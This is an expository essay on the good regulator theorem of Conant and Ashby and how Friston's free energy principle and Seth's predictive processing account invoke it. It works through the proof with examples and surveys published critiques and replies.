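# How the free energy principle and predictive processing use the good regulator theorem

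## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in the paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The neuroscientists Karl Friston and Anil Seth, and others who share their general view of the brain, cite it to support the much broader claim that anything which keeps itself in existence must embody a model of its environment.

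Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of an event's probability, so an event with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, such as images on the retina and the objects that produce them. Given such a model and an observation, one can in principle calculate the observation's surprise and the posterior, which is the probability of each possible cause given the observation. These calculations are often too hard in practice, so variational free energy is used as a more tractable substitute for surprise. It depends on the observation and on approximate beliefs about the causes. It is never smaller than the surprise, and it equals the surprise when the approximate beliefs match the true posterior. The free energy principle is Friston's claim that one can describe any system that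 persists apart from its environment as minimising variational free energy.

Predictive processing is a theory about brains in particular. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, Seth (2015) describes perception as the brain inferring the most likely causes of its sensory signals. In Seth's account, the brain has direct access only to the signals, so it predicts them from a model of their causes. It then reduces the error between predicted and actual signals by revising the model or by acting.

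The free energy principle and predictive processing both came decades after 1970. Conant and Ashby's proof is about a page long and uses entropy and some elementary probability.

### The set-up and the proof

Conant and Ashby took their picture of regulation from a 1950 book by Gerd Sommerhoff, and illustrated it with a hunter firing at a pheasant. Disturbances come from the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. The regulator is the set of relevant variables in the hunter's brain. The regulated system, which they call the "reguland", is everything else in the dynamics of bird and gun. The good outcomes are those in which the shot hits the bird.

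The proof uses three sets: the events S in the regulated system, the events R in the regulator (roughly, its actions) and the outcomes Z. A fixed mapping ψ assigns one outcome to each pair of action r and state s. The states occur with fixed probabilities p(S). In the proof, a regulator is just a table of conditional probabilities p(R|S), which gives the chance of each action in each state.

Success could mean several things here. Conant and Ashby consider landing in the set of good outcomes, or keeping the root-mean-square error small, and settle on a third criterion, that the entropy of the outcomes should be as low as possible. Entropy measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is:

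H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is the average surprise of the outcomes, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. Conant and Ashby preferred it because it applies even when one can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. However, it doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrows an example from an earlier primer by Daniel Scholten. A thermostat that holds a room at 350°F with near certainty does almost perfectly by this measure. Harwood advises treating low entropy as generally necessary for a useful regulator, but not sufficient.

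The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator selects its action by a function h from S to R, so each state determines a single action.

In a regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy, every action that has positive probability in a given state leads to the same outcome. To prove this, suppose that in some state s such a regulator sometimes performs action r₁ and sometimes r₂, with different outcomes z₁ and z₂, and let z₁ be the outcome that is at least as probable overall. Shifting a little probability from r₂ to r₁ in that state makes z₁ more probable and z₂ less probable by the same amount. This makes the two probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy. But the regulator already had the lowest possible entropy, so the supposition is false.

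The rest of the proof simplifies the regulator. If several actions in state s all produce the same outcome, giving any one of them probability 1 and dropping the others does not change the entropy. Doing this for every state leaves a table of ones and zeros, which is a function from states to actions. "Simplest" means only that all randomness that doesn't affect the outcome has been removed from the regulator.

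### A worked example

Let the state s be 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and let the outcome be the remainder after dividing s + r by 3.

| Outcome z | s = 0 (probability 1/2) | s = 1 (probability 1/4) | s = 2 (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| r = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the regulator always performs the same action, each state leads to a different outcome, so the outcomes keep the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. The rule r = −s mod 3 (action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2) makes the outcome 0 every time, so the entropy is zero.

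To illustrate the lemma, suppose the regulator follows this rule except that in state 0 it tosses a fair coin to choose between actions 0 and 1. Outcome 1 then occurs a quarter of the time, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If the coin is weighted 90 to 10 in favour of action 0, the entropy falls to about 0.29 bits. It reaches zero only if the regulator always takes action 0 in state 0.

Two other rules do equally well. Playing 1 − s mod 3 makes the outcome 1 every time, and playing 2 − s mod 3 makes it 2, and the entropy criterion gives no reason to prefer any of the three. (Conant and Ashby assume, to keep the proof short, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The example breaks that assumption, but the argument applies to each optimal rule separately, so nothing goes wrong.)

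So far, calling the regulator a "model" is at least tolerable. Under the rule r = −s mod 3, each state has its own action, so anyone who observed the action could work out the state. The regulator's behaviour carries all 1.5 bits of information about S.

If we change one row of the table so that action 0 leads to outcome 0 in every state, a regulator that always performs action 0 keeps the entropy of the outcome at zero. It is optimal, it contains no randomness, and its action is a constant function of the state. It therefore meets the theorem's conditions, yet it carries no information about S. The old rule still works, since it also gives outcome 0 in all three states. By the theorem's standard, the two rules are equally simple and equally models of the system, although the old rule tracks every change in the system and the constant rule responds to none. Harwood thinks it is not sensible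 to call the constant regulator a model of S, and it is hard to disagree.

### Where the theorem falls short of the title

Conant and Ashby concede part of the problem in their comments on the proof, where they grant that some optimal regulators are not models of what they regulate and say that all of these are unnecessarily complex. With the altered table, one example is a regulator that tosses a coin in state 1 to choose between actions 0 and 2. The coin doesn't affect the outcome, but it means the action is no longer a function of the state. So "every" in the title is wrong by the paper's own account. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, crediting it to earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth, and then offer a different theorem based on a different notion of model.

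"Good" also has a stricter meaning in the theorem than in ordinary use, because the proof by contradiction works only at the exact minimum of entropy. In the original table, the regulator with the 90-to-10 coin removes about four fifths of the entropy that a fixed action would leave, which most people would call good regulation. Yet its action is not a function of the state, and the theorem does not apply to it. Real regulators presumably all fall somewhat short of the minimum too.

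Conant and Ashby recognize that "model" is hard to define and spend a whole section on it. They begin with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which anyone would accept as a model, and move by small steps to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map that preserves only the connections. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. They hope mathematics will help, through isomorphism (a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure), but find about as many definitions of isomorphism as of "model". They remark that adjusting the definitions could make practically any assertion true, including the one in their title.

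Conant and Ashby concluded that the regulator's actions are the system's events as seen through a mapping. In the abstract, they write that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", but the mapping may send many states, or even all of them, to one action. The proof doesn't involve prediction, because it has no time in it, only one state, one action and one outcome. Nor does it involve learning, or belief in the sense of a state that represents how probable things are. Conant and Ashby do note that if the probabilities of the states drift slowly, the best mapping will drift with them, but this only describes which regulator is best at each moment and doesn't explain how a regulator would find the new mapping.

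According to Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the standing criticism is that the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that its proof does not clearly establish its main claim.

Baez, a mathematical physicist, had reached a similar view in a 2016 blog post called "The Internal Model Principle". He got stuck reading the paper and complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and do not clearly state their assumptions or conclusions. He wrote down his own guess at the core of the theorem instead. The title of his post refers to a later result in control theory by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, which Ruffini describes as the rigorous statement that fills a similar role. In its classical form, this result covers linear systems. To cancel a given class of disturbances perfectly, and keep doing so when the system it controls varies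 a little, a controller must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. For example, it needs an oscillator to cancel a sine wave. This is a more demanding sense of "model" than a function from states to actions, and the result rests on narrower assumptions.

### Wentworth's objection and his repair

In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) suspects that Conant and Ashby's paper has the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. His main technical complaint is that they begin with a regulator that receives some information about the disturbances, but carry out the proof for one whose action may depend on the full state of S, without saying that they have changed the problem. A regulator that receives the full state needs no modelling to make its action a function of that state. An identity function, which returns whatever it receives, would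 count as a model of a system of any complexity.

The assumption is also strong in practice, because few regulators have complete information about what they regulate. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), which seeks a usable definition of "world model", credits the theorem as an inspiration but warns that it relies on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

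Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages, first giving the regulator an input X instead of S and assuming that X determines the state exactly. The original proof still works, and its conclusion becomes a little more meaningful, because the best regulator now acts as if it had reconstructed s from X and then used s to choose its action. When X is only partly informative, Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility and shows that the simplest optimal regulator's action depends only on the posterior, the probabilities of the states given X.

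A regulator can behave as if it computes probabilities without computing any, so this conclusion is still weak. In the last stage, Wentworth therefore adds memory. The regulator receives X, stores something about it, later receives Y, and then acts. Y determines which "game" the regulator is playing, meaning which actions are good in which states. Storage uses resources, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while still playing every game optimally.

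The two tables from the worked example show why this helps. Suppose the regulator observes s in the morning, learns which table applies only in the evening, and must then keep the outcome at 0. If only the altered table can come up, the regulator's memory can stay empty, since action 0 always works. If the original table might come up as well, the memory has to distinguish all three states. If the morning observation is noisy and the range of possible tables is wide enough, the memory has to preserve the probability of each state, and a regulator that stores as little as possible will preserve nothing else. Wentworth showed that the stored information then matches the Bayesian posterior exactly, up to a choice of code.

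That is a model in something like the ordinary sense, and it sits inside the regulator. But this result depends on four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions; its information must arrive in at least two batches; it must be penalized for what it stores, so that it stores the minimum; and the possible games must be varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one game requires different play. An organism with a narrow repertoire could easily fail the last condition, and it could then do without such a model, as the constant regulator does.

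Wentworth left open whether the result for partial information also holds for minimum entropy, Conant and Ashby's own criterion. This was in doubt because a regulator can produce a nearly certain outcome for each input and still have widely scattered outcomes overall, if that outcome differs from one input to the next. Harwood's follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, shows that the result does hold, even when chance also affects the outcome, and without Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Harwood notes that the theorem relates a regulator's inputs to its outputs and does not specify its internal structure. The same is true of the 1970 theorem.

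### Regulation by error and regulation by cause

Conant and Ashby distinguish two kinds of regulator by how they get information about a disturbance. An error-controlled regulator gets it only through the disturbance's effects on the system, so it cannot respond until some effect has occurred. The entropy of its outcomes therefore cannot fall to zero. A cause-controlled regulator gets the information directly from the source of the disturbance and can, in principle, be perfect.

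Conant and Ashby use a cow to illustrate the difference between error control and cause control. A centre in the cow's brain generates more heat when the temperature of its blood falls. This is error control, because the blood has to cool first. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling. This is cause control, because the nervous system has sensed the cold at the skin and acted before the error occurred. Conant and Ashby regard error control as primitive and "demonstrably inferior", and suggest that the higher organisms evolve away from it. They say that the rest of the paper is about cause control, though much of it should hold for error control too.

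This matters more than its place in the paper suggests, because much real regulation uses feedback. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's explanation, pointed out that an ordinary room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and compares it with a setting. It does not measure the weather outside, so no arrow runs from S to R. On Kennaway's view, the thermostat therefore falls outside the theorem, as does every control system that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can divide time into steps and treat each step as a separate instance of the diagram. Kennaway was unpersuaded, partly because thermostats work in continuous time and partly because engineers get very precise temperature control from feedback with no apparent model.

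Harwood's manoeuvre seems fine for the latest reading, which is part of the state at any one step, so the regulator can respond to it. But the reading does not include the draught about to come through the door, so the thermostat lacks the complete information that the 1970 proof requires. The later version applies instead, because it allows partial information, but it supports only the "as if" conclusion.

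### From regulators to brains

Conant and Ashby meant their theorem to apply to the brain from the start. In the abstract, they call it an "interesting corollary" that the living brain, so far as it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming a model or models of its environment. They write in the introduction that others had often suggested this, but only as a possibility, and that a proof of necessity would provide the basis for a "theoretical neurology". In the discussion, they argue that engineers who understand pumping know what a heart ought to do and can measure how well it does it, and that a theory of regulation should allow the same for brains. They end the paper by declaring that the brain "must" model its environment and that there can be no more question about it.

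The theorem does not prove Conant and Ashby's claim that the brain must proceed "in learning" by forming a model of "its environment". For the theorem to apply, the brain would have to reduce the entropy of its outcomes to the exact minimum, use no unnecessary randomness, and be able to respond to the complete state of whatever it regulates. Conant and Ashby say that the regulator must meet the stated conditions, but they don't argue that brains do. Nothing in the mathematics corresponds to the phrase "in learning". They also replace "the system being regulated" with "its environment", which is reasonable for a hunter and a pheasant but much less obviously so for a cow keeping its own blood warm. Even granting all of this, the theorem would show only that the brain's actions are a function of the system's states, and that function could be constant.

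Conant and Ashby themselves extended the theorem from regulators to brains, in the abstract and closing line of their 1970 paper, so the extension did not originate with Friston and Seth.

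## Friston's argument from persistence to a model of the environment

Friston's argument that whatever persists must model its environment does not use the good regulator theorem as a premise. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, refers to the theorem twice. In the introduction, he cites Conant and Ashby's paper as a precedent for the idea that organisms keep their sensory states within bounds by inferring the causes of those states. After the proof, he remarks that his result is "exactly consistent with the good regulator theorem", which he paraphrases as "every good regulator is a model of its environment". He is claiming that two separate results agree. His paraphrase also replaces "system" with "environment", as Conant and Ashby did when they turned to the brain.

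Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) make a stronger claim in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, writing that the principle "generalizes and makes precise Ashby's notion" that a good regulator must be a model. A generalisation in the mathematical sense would include the 1970 theorem as a special case, but they do not derive the theorem from the principle. They also warn that they present the principle in its best light in the main text and leave the more serious doubts to the appendix.

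### The 2013 derivation

Earlier versions of the argument were roughly that a system that failed to minimise free energy could not keep the entropy of its sensory states bounded, so it would not last. Organisms do last, so they must minimise free energy. Friston found this "somewhat tautological" and reversed it. He starts from a system that exists, in a precise sense, and tries to show that it will appear to minimise free energy.

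The system is a collection of quantities x that change according to dx/dt = f(x) + ω. The flow f is the systematic part of the motion, and ω is random noise. Friston assumes the system is ergodic, which means that in the long run the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed probability p(x).

He then divides the states into four groups. In a cell, the internal states belong to the interior, the sensory states to the surface membrane, and the active states to structures such as the protein filaments beneath it. Everything else is external. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, which means that the internal and external states are statistically independent once the blanket's states are known. Internal and active states do not respond directly to external states. Friston thinks that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances.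 He denies that a candle flame has one, however, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

The next step rewrites the flow in terms of the long-run distribution:

f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p(x)

Here ∇ ln p(x) is the slope of the log probability, Γ is the strength of the noise, and R adds a circulating ("solenoidal") motion along the contours of equal probability. The system moves towards its most frequently visited states along a winding path.

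An example with one variable shows how little this assumes. Let x flow towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero, with noise of strength Γ = 1. In the long run x follows a bell curve with variance 1, so ln p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant, and its slope is −x, the same as the flow. The two must agree because the curve peaks at zero only as a result of the flow keeping x near zero.

Here e stands for the external states, i for the internal states and b for the blanket. The flow of internal and active states does not depend directly on e, so Friston averages over e and finds that these states climb the slope of ln p(b, i), the log probability of the system's own states.

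Beliefs enter at this point. Friston lets the internal states set the parameters of a probability distribution q(e|i) over external states. For example, i might be the mean of a bell curve. The generative model is the long-run distribution p itself. The free energy is then

F(b, i) = −ln p(b, i) + D[q(e|i) ‖ p(e|b, i)]

The first term is the surprise of the system's own states. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the true posterior, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

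According to Friston's free energy lemma, the internal and active states flow down the slope of F. In the previous step, however, they flowed down the slope of the surprise alone. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, both descriptions can hold only if the divergence adds nothing to the slope. Friston infers that the divergence must be at its minimum and that q must equal the posterior, so that the internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

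Friston illustrates the idea with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 molecule-like subsystems. He treated the eight most interconnected ones as internal, identified their blanket, and used the internal activity to predict the movements of the 82 external subsystems. Five of these were more predictable than the best case in a control analysis that reversed the external movements in time. The analysis used internal activity from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment, so it tested whether internal activity and external movements were correlated, not whether the first could be used to forecast the second. Friston compares the coupling to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which fell into step through the beam that held them, though few people would say that one of those clocks has a model of the other. He also asks whether the internal states predict the external events or cause them.

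### From average surprise to entropy

Ergodicity also links Friston's argument to Conant and Ashby's. It makes the average surprise over time equal to the average surprise over the long-run distribution, which is the entropy. Conant and Ashby's H(Z) is the same kind of average, but over outcomes rather than the system's own internal, sensory and active states, which Friston uses. Since free energy is never smaller than surprise, its average is never smaller than this entropy. Friston concludes that action will appear to place an upper bound on the system's entropy and so preserve its integrity.

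However, Friston means something different by "minimise" than Conant and Ashby do. Conant and Ashby compare all possible regulators and consider only those with the lowest entropy. Friston makes no such comparison. If the pull on x in the one-variable case becomes a hundred times weaker, the variance rises from 1 to 100 and x typically strays ten times as far from zero, yet the flow still climbs ln p(x) as the formula requires. With either pull, the entropy is constant once the system has settled, because the noise raises the average surprise as fast as the flow lowers it. The argument therefore applies to bad regulators as well as good ones, provided that they settle into some stable distribution.

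Friston recognises the related problem that low entropy is not enough to characterise living things, since a petrified stone also has low entropy but does not act on its surroundings.

### Biehl, Pollock and Kanai's objections

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) break the 2013 argument into six steps and conclude that three of them fail.

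The literature defines the Markov blanket in two ways. Under the first definition, external and internal states do not directly influence each other. Under the second, they are statistically independent once the state of the blanket is known. Biehl and colleagues show that neither definition implies the other by constructing small linear systems that satisfy only one of them. Millidge and colleagues give more intuitive examples. Water can only enter or leave a cell by passing through its wall, but as it seeps through, the concentrations inside and outside become correlated. Conversely, molecules pass directly between two neighbouring patches of gas at equilibrium, but the small fluctuations in the patches' densities are uncorrelated.

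The lemma is false as stated. Biehl and colleagues present systems that have both kinds of blanket, but for which no q that depends only on the internal states yields the required flow. If q can also depend on the blanket, the lemma is trivially true, because one can set q equal to the posterior.

The final inference also fails. A divergence whose gradient is zero everywhere is constant, but not necessarily zero. Biehl and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily large, so q may be very different from the posterior.

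Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accepting some of these observations but denying that any of them undermines the principle. They agree that the two definitions of a blanket are independent, and say that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, which the early papers had not made explicit. They also say the principle is only that one can always read self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that self-organisation minimises variational free energy. Finally, they object that the critique overlooks what carries the beliefs. In their current version, this is the expected internal state given the blanket, not the internal state at any moment.

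That last objection does not make the 2013 proof valid, because q in that proof depends on the internal states themselves. Biehl and colleagues seem right to regard the version with expected states as a different proposal, outside the scope of their critique.

### The map from internal to external states

In the newer version, each blanket state b has an expected internal state and an expected external state. Suppose these are 0.5b and 0.8b, so that they are 5 and 8 when b is 10. Multiplying the expected internal state by 1.6 always gives the expected external state. This map lets each expected internal state stand for a belief about the external states, namely a distribution centred on 1.6 times its value.

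Suppose the expected internal state is 0 whatever b is, while the expected external state is still 0.8b. The map would have to send 0 to 8 when b is 10 and to 16 when b is 20. No function can do both, so there is no map. Here the newer version is stricter than the 1970 theorem, which counts a regulator as a model even if it always performs the same action.

The map runs in the opposite direction from Conant and Ashby's function h, which goes from states of the system to actions of the regulator. The map can also be inverted. In the example, dividing the external expectation by 1.6 recovers the internal one. The map does not identify either side as the regulator, and Millidge and colleagues point out that the mathematics is symmetrical, so the environment models the organism just as the organism models the environment.

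The map also does not show that either side tracks the other. For example, such a map could relate the ice-cream sales expected at the day's temperature to the number of swimmers expected at that temperature. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) find that, for linear systems, the map depends only on how strongly each side correlates with the blanket. It can exist even when the supposed blanket does not make the two sides independent.

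A further difficulty is that the expected internal state is a function of b, so it cannot carry more information about the outside than the blanket does. Biehl and colleagues therefore doubt that the internal states, as opposed to the blanket, encode the beliefs. The blanket condition also means that once b is known, even the actual internal state adds nothing about the external states. In their appendix, Millidge and colleagues credit Biehl with the observation that this appears to rule out any accumulation of knowledge inside the system. A squirrel may remember where it buried a nut when nothing in its present sensations or movements reveals the place. Its brain then holds information about the outside that its blanket lacks, which breaks the condition. Yet such a memory is the most obvious example of an internal model, and in Wentworth's repaired theorem, the model is located in this kind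 of memory.

Friston and colleagues answer that the size of the divergence does not matter so long as it is roughly the same everywhere, since adding a constant to the surprise leaves its slopes unchanged. They concede that nothing guarantees this uniformity. Their answer works for the system's motion but is less convincing for its beliefs. In the example above, let the true posterior be a bell curve centred on 0.8b with variance 1, and let q be the same curve centred on 0.8b + 10. With natural logarithms the divergence is 50 for every b, so it has no slope. The system would count as performing approximate inference even though the mean of its beliefs was always ten standard deviations too high.

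Their alternative is to stipulate that q is the posterior, which makes the inference exact. Millidge and colleagues call this something of a mathematical trick, though they think it is useful.

### The premises compared

| | Conant and Ashby's theorem | Friston's derivation and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | A separate system, judged by its outcomes | The system's own internal and blanket states |
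| What is minimal | The entropy of the outcomes, compared across all possible regulators | No minimum across systems; the flow points down the slope of free energy |
| Access to the outside | The action may depend on the full state of the regulated system | Internal states respond to external states only through the blanket |
| What "model" means | The action is a function of the system's state | Internal states, or later their expected values, set the parameters of beliefs about external states |
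| Which systems qualify | Any table of states, actions and outcomes with fixed probabilities, given an optimal regulator with no needless randomness | Noisy systems in continuous time with a stable long-run distribution and a Markov blanket |

Friston could hardly have used the 1970 theorem as a premise. Its proof requires a regulator that can respond to the full state of what it regulates, and internal states behind a blanket normally can't do this. The later versions by Wentworth and Harwood allow partial information, but they still require an optimal regulator, and Friston does not show that internal states regulate anything optimally.

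The theorem does not follow from the free energy principle either. Friston's formulas don't apply to the three-state tables used earlier to illustrate Conant and Ashby's proof, because those tables have no flow, noise or passage of time. "Generalizes" is therefore too strong. "Makes precise" is fairer, since the newer version specifies which internal quantity corresponds to which external one, but this relation is different from the one in the 1970 proof.

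### Which systems meet the conditions

The free energy principle seems broad because it is claimed to apply to anything that persists. Aguilera and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the walkthrough, tested this claim on weakly coupled linear systems, which are about the simplest in which the argument could work. The argument requires a blanket and no solenoidal coupling between the groups of states, and they found that these conditions occur together only in a narrow range of cases. Broadly, each group must influence its neighbours exactly as strongly as they influence it. Organisms rarely meet this condition; for example, a lamp affects an eye far more than the eye affects the lamp.

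They also object to a step in the newer version, which treats the average flow of the external states, given b, as the rate at which the expected external state changes. In the earlier example, the expected external state is 0.8b, so it rises from 0.8 to 1.6 when b rises from 1 to 2. But under the assumption of no solenoidal coupling, the average flow is zero at both values of b and doesn't reflect this change. In simulations with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, the trajectory calculated from the average flow drifted randomly, while the actual expected external state did not.

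Friston and colleagues had already said that the inferential reading "emerges only in expectation", which they compare to the way neuroscientists average many brain responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues think this means we can learn little from the principle about any particular organism, much as knowing that a population maximises fitness on average is little help in predicting what one animal will do next. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), a comment on their critique, defends the principle on other grounds. It accepts that the earlier equations were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argues that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and free energy, particularly their slopes and minima.

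The appendix to the walkthrough adds assumptions that are harder to reconcile with biology. The noise must be Gaussian, unrelated from one instant to the next, and equally strong in every state, and the map must exist and be smooth. X-rays reach neurons without passing through the senses, so even the blanket around a brain is only approximate. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the principle may still hold locally, over short enough periods, but add that someone would need to show this.

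The argument assumes that the environment, too, has a stable long-run distribution, and this assumption matters most for the comparison with Conant and Ashby. Millidge and colleagues observe that a person's body can stay in its steady state while they go for a walk or fly to a conference, although their surroundings change completely. The original puzzle was how an organism stays the same while its environment changes. Millidge and colleagues suspect that, by assuming a steady environment, the principle may address the wrong question.

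## Seth's argument from bodily regulation to predictive models

Seth starts from the fact that Friston's derivation has trouble with, that a body stays much the same while its surroundings change. Where Friston asks what must be true of anything that persists, Seth asks what a brain is for, and answers that it keeps a body alive. The argument in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* has three steps:

1. Cognition, including perception and action, serves to keep an organism's essential variables within the limits that life requires. These are quantities such as blood pressure, heart rate and blood sugar.
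2. The organism therefore needs a control mechanism complex enough to counter the disturbances it meets. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety.
3. The mechanism must also instantiate a model of the system it controls. This is the good regulator theorem, and Seth takes the "system" to include the body, the environment and their interactions.

Unlike Friston, Seth uses the good regulator theorem as a premise. He concludes that perception follows from the need to regulate the body and is not a stage in building an inner picture of the world.

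### Requisite variety and the homeostat

In 1956, Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can force down variety". In Seth's version, a successful controller must be able to enter at least as many states as the system it controls. The original table from the worked example shows why. With all three actions, the regulator can hold the outcome at 0. Without action 2, it can at best produce one outcome in two of the states and another in the third, which leaves at least 0.81 bits of entropy.

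The law holds only where the same action has different outcomes in different states. In the altered table, one action is enough. Some biological defences work like this, such as a tortoise's shell, which protects the animal from many predators without responding to any of them.

Step 1 also involves an easier task than the theorem, because an essential variable only has to stay within limits. Suppose outcomes 0 and 1 in the original table are survivable and outcome 2 is fatal. A regulator that lacks action 2 can still survive every state by taking action 0 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. Both actions are safe in state 0, so it can choose between them by tossing a coin. If it does, its action is not a function of the state and its outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, so the theorem does not apply to it. A regulator that always took the same action in state 0 would survive equally well, but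 step 1 does not require an organism to do this.

Seth also borrows Ashby's homeostat, a machine made of four connected units. Each unit had a metal needle in a trough of water with an electric field across it, and the unit was stable when its needle was near the centre. When a needle strayed too far, the unit kept changing the electrical resistances of its connections at random until the machine stabilised. Seth distinguishes two levels of feedback in the homeostat. The first works like a thermostat, and the second reorganises the first when it fails.

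The homeostat achieves stability without predicting anything. Seth reads the 1970 paper as an advance on it because he takes the paper to imply that controllers with models can do better than random changes. They probably can, since random search takes about a thousand tries on average to find the one working combination of ten two-way switches. But the theorem does not cover how a system finds its rule, so this advantage does not follow from it.

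### Control before perception

Histories of predictive processing usually begin with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who described perception as inference. Wiese's commentary on Seth's paper, *Perceptual Presence in the Kuhnian-Popperian Bayesian Brain*, contrasts "action as hypothesis-testing" with "action as predictive control". Helmholtz saw each voluntary movement that changes how an object looks as an experiment to check whether we have understood it correctly, whereas Seth thinks action mainly serves to control the essential variables, and perception helps with that. Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’* treats Seth's cybernetic view as one of three main philosophical interpretations of the free energy principle. The other two are a Helmholtzian interpretation and an "enactive" one that stresses the possibilities for action an environment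 offers.

In *Inference to the Best Prediction*, his reply to Wiese, Seth proposes that the best predictions are those that allow control under a wide range of disturbances. His favourite example is a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues described in 2006. The robot started with no information about its own shape. It generated several candidate models of its body, made movements for which the candidates predicted different sensations, and kept the models that predicted best. It then used the resulting model to walk, and repeated the process when it lost a leg. Seth says that the robot's self-model only has to work, and that its accuracy doesn't matter.

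Because he gives priority to control, Seth makes the unusual claim that predictive processing applies more naturally to interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition, than to vision. An unexpected level of blood oxygen is probably dangerous, whereas an unexpected sight is often harmless and sometimes welcome. Seth therefore explains emotion as inference about the body, in which a feeling is the brain's best guess at the causes of signals from the heart, the gut and the blood. Older theories combined the perception of bodily changes with a separate cognitive appraisal of the situation. Seth replaces both with predictions at many levels of abstraction. *Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018) extends the account to the experience of being a body, which it calls "instrumental interoceptive inference".

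### From low blood sugar to a meal

Suppose the brain predicts the signals that go with a blood sugar of 5 millimoles per litre, a normal level before a meal, and the actual level falls to 4. The brain can lower its prediction to 4, or the body can raise its blood sugar to 5. Both remove the prediction error equally well, but an animal that always did the first would die. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe such a creature, which slows its metabolism whenever nutrients become scarcer and eventually starves.

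In Seth's account, the choice depends on precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable a signal is. The brain strongly expects blood sugar to stay stable, so it gives the error high precision. The error changes expectations at higher levels, and the person feels hungry. Lasting hunger is unexpected too, so it produces further errors at levels where the brain combines signals from the body with sights and smells. At those levels, the brain predicts the sequence of sensations involved in finding and eating something sweet. If food is available, the person makes the predictions come true by eating. If it isn't, reflexes start to break down the body's fat, perhaps while the person looks for food.

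*Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* explains autonomic reflexes, which control the internal organs, by analogy with movement. In active inference, the brain sends a prediction of how a limb will feel rather than commands to the muscles, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the limb until the prediction is correct. Autonomic reflexes similarly adjust blood pressure and blood sugar until they match the brain's predictions.

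The prediction of 5 is therefore closer to a thermostat's setting than to a forecast. People normally revise a forecast that turns out wrong, but this prediction keeps the animal alive because it is hard to revise. So "model" in this example covers both a target for blood sugar and some knowledge of which actions will raise it, and only the knowledge is much like a model of the world in the ordinary sense.

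### The Watt governor

Seth is careful about step 3. He writes that Conant and Ashby were "attempting to formally show" their claim, without saying that they succeeded. He sets aside the broadest versions of the free energy principle, in which even a fish's body is an implicit model of the water, and focuses on brains that plausibly perform explicit inference. He also calls cybernetics "agnostic" about whether controllers need explicit predictive models. He says a controller can satisfy the theorem with an implicit model if the environment is fairly stable and the right responses are fairly simple.

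His example is the governor that James Watt used to steady the speed of steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the engine.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that cognition need not involve representations. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target and calculate how far to move the valve. The governor does none of this, and van Gelder thought that equations for how the arms and the engine act on each other explained it better than a computational description. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people are uncomfortable calling the governor representational mostly because its parts interact only through forces.

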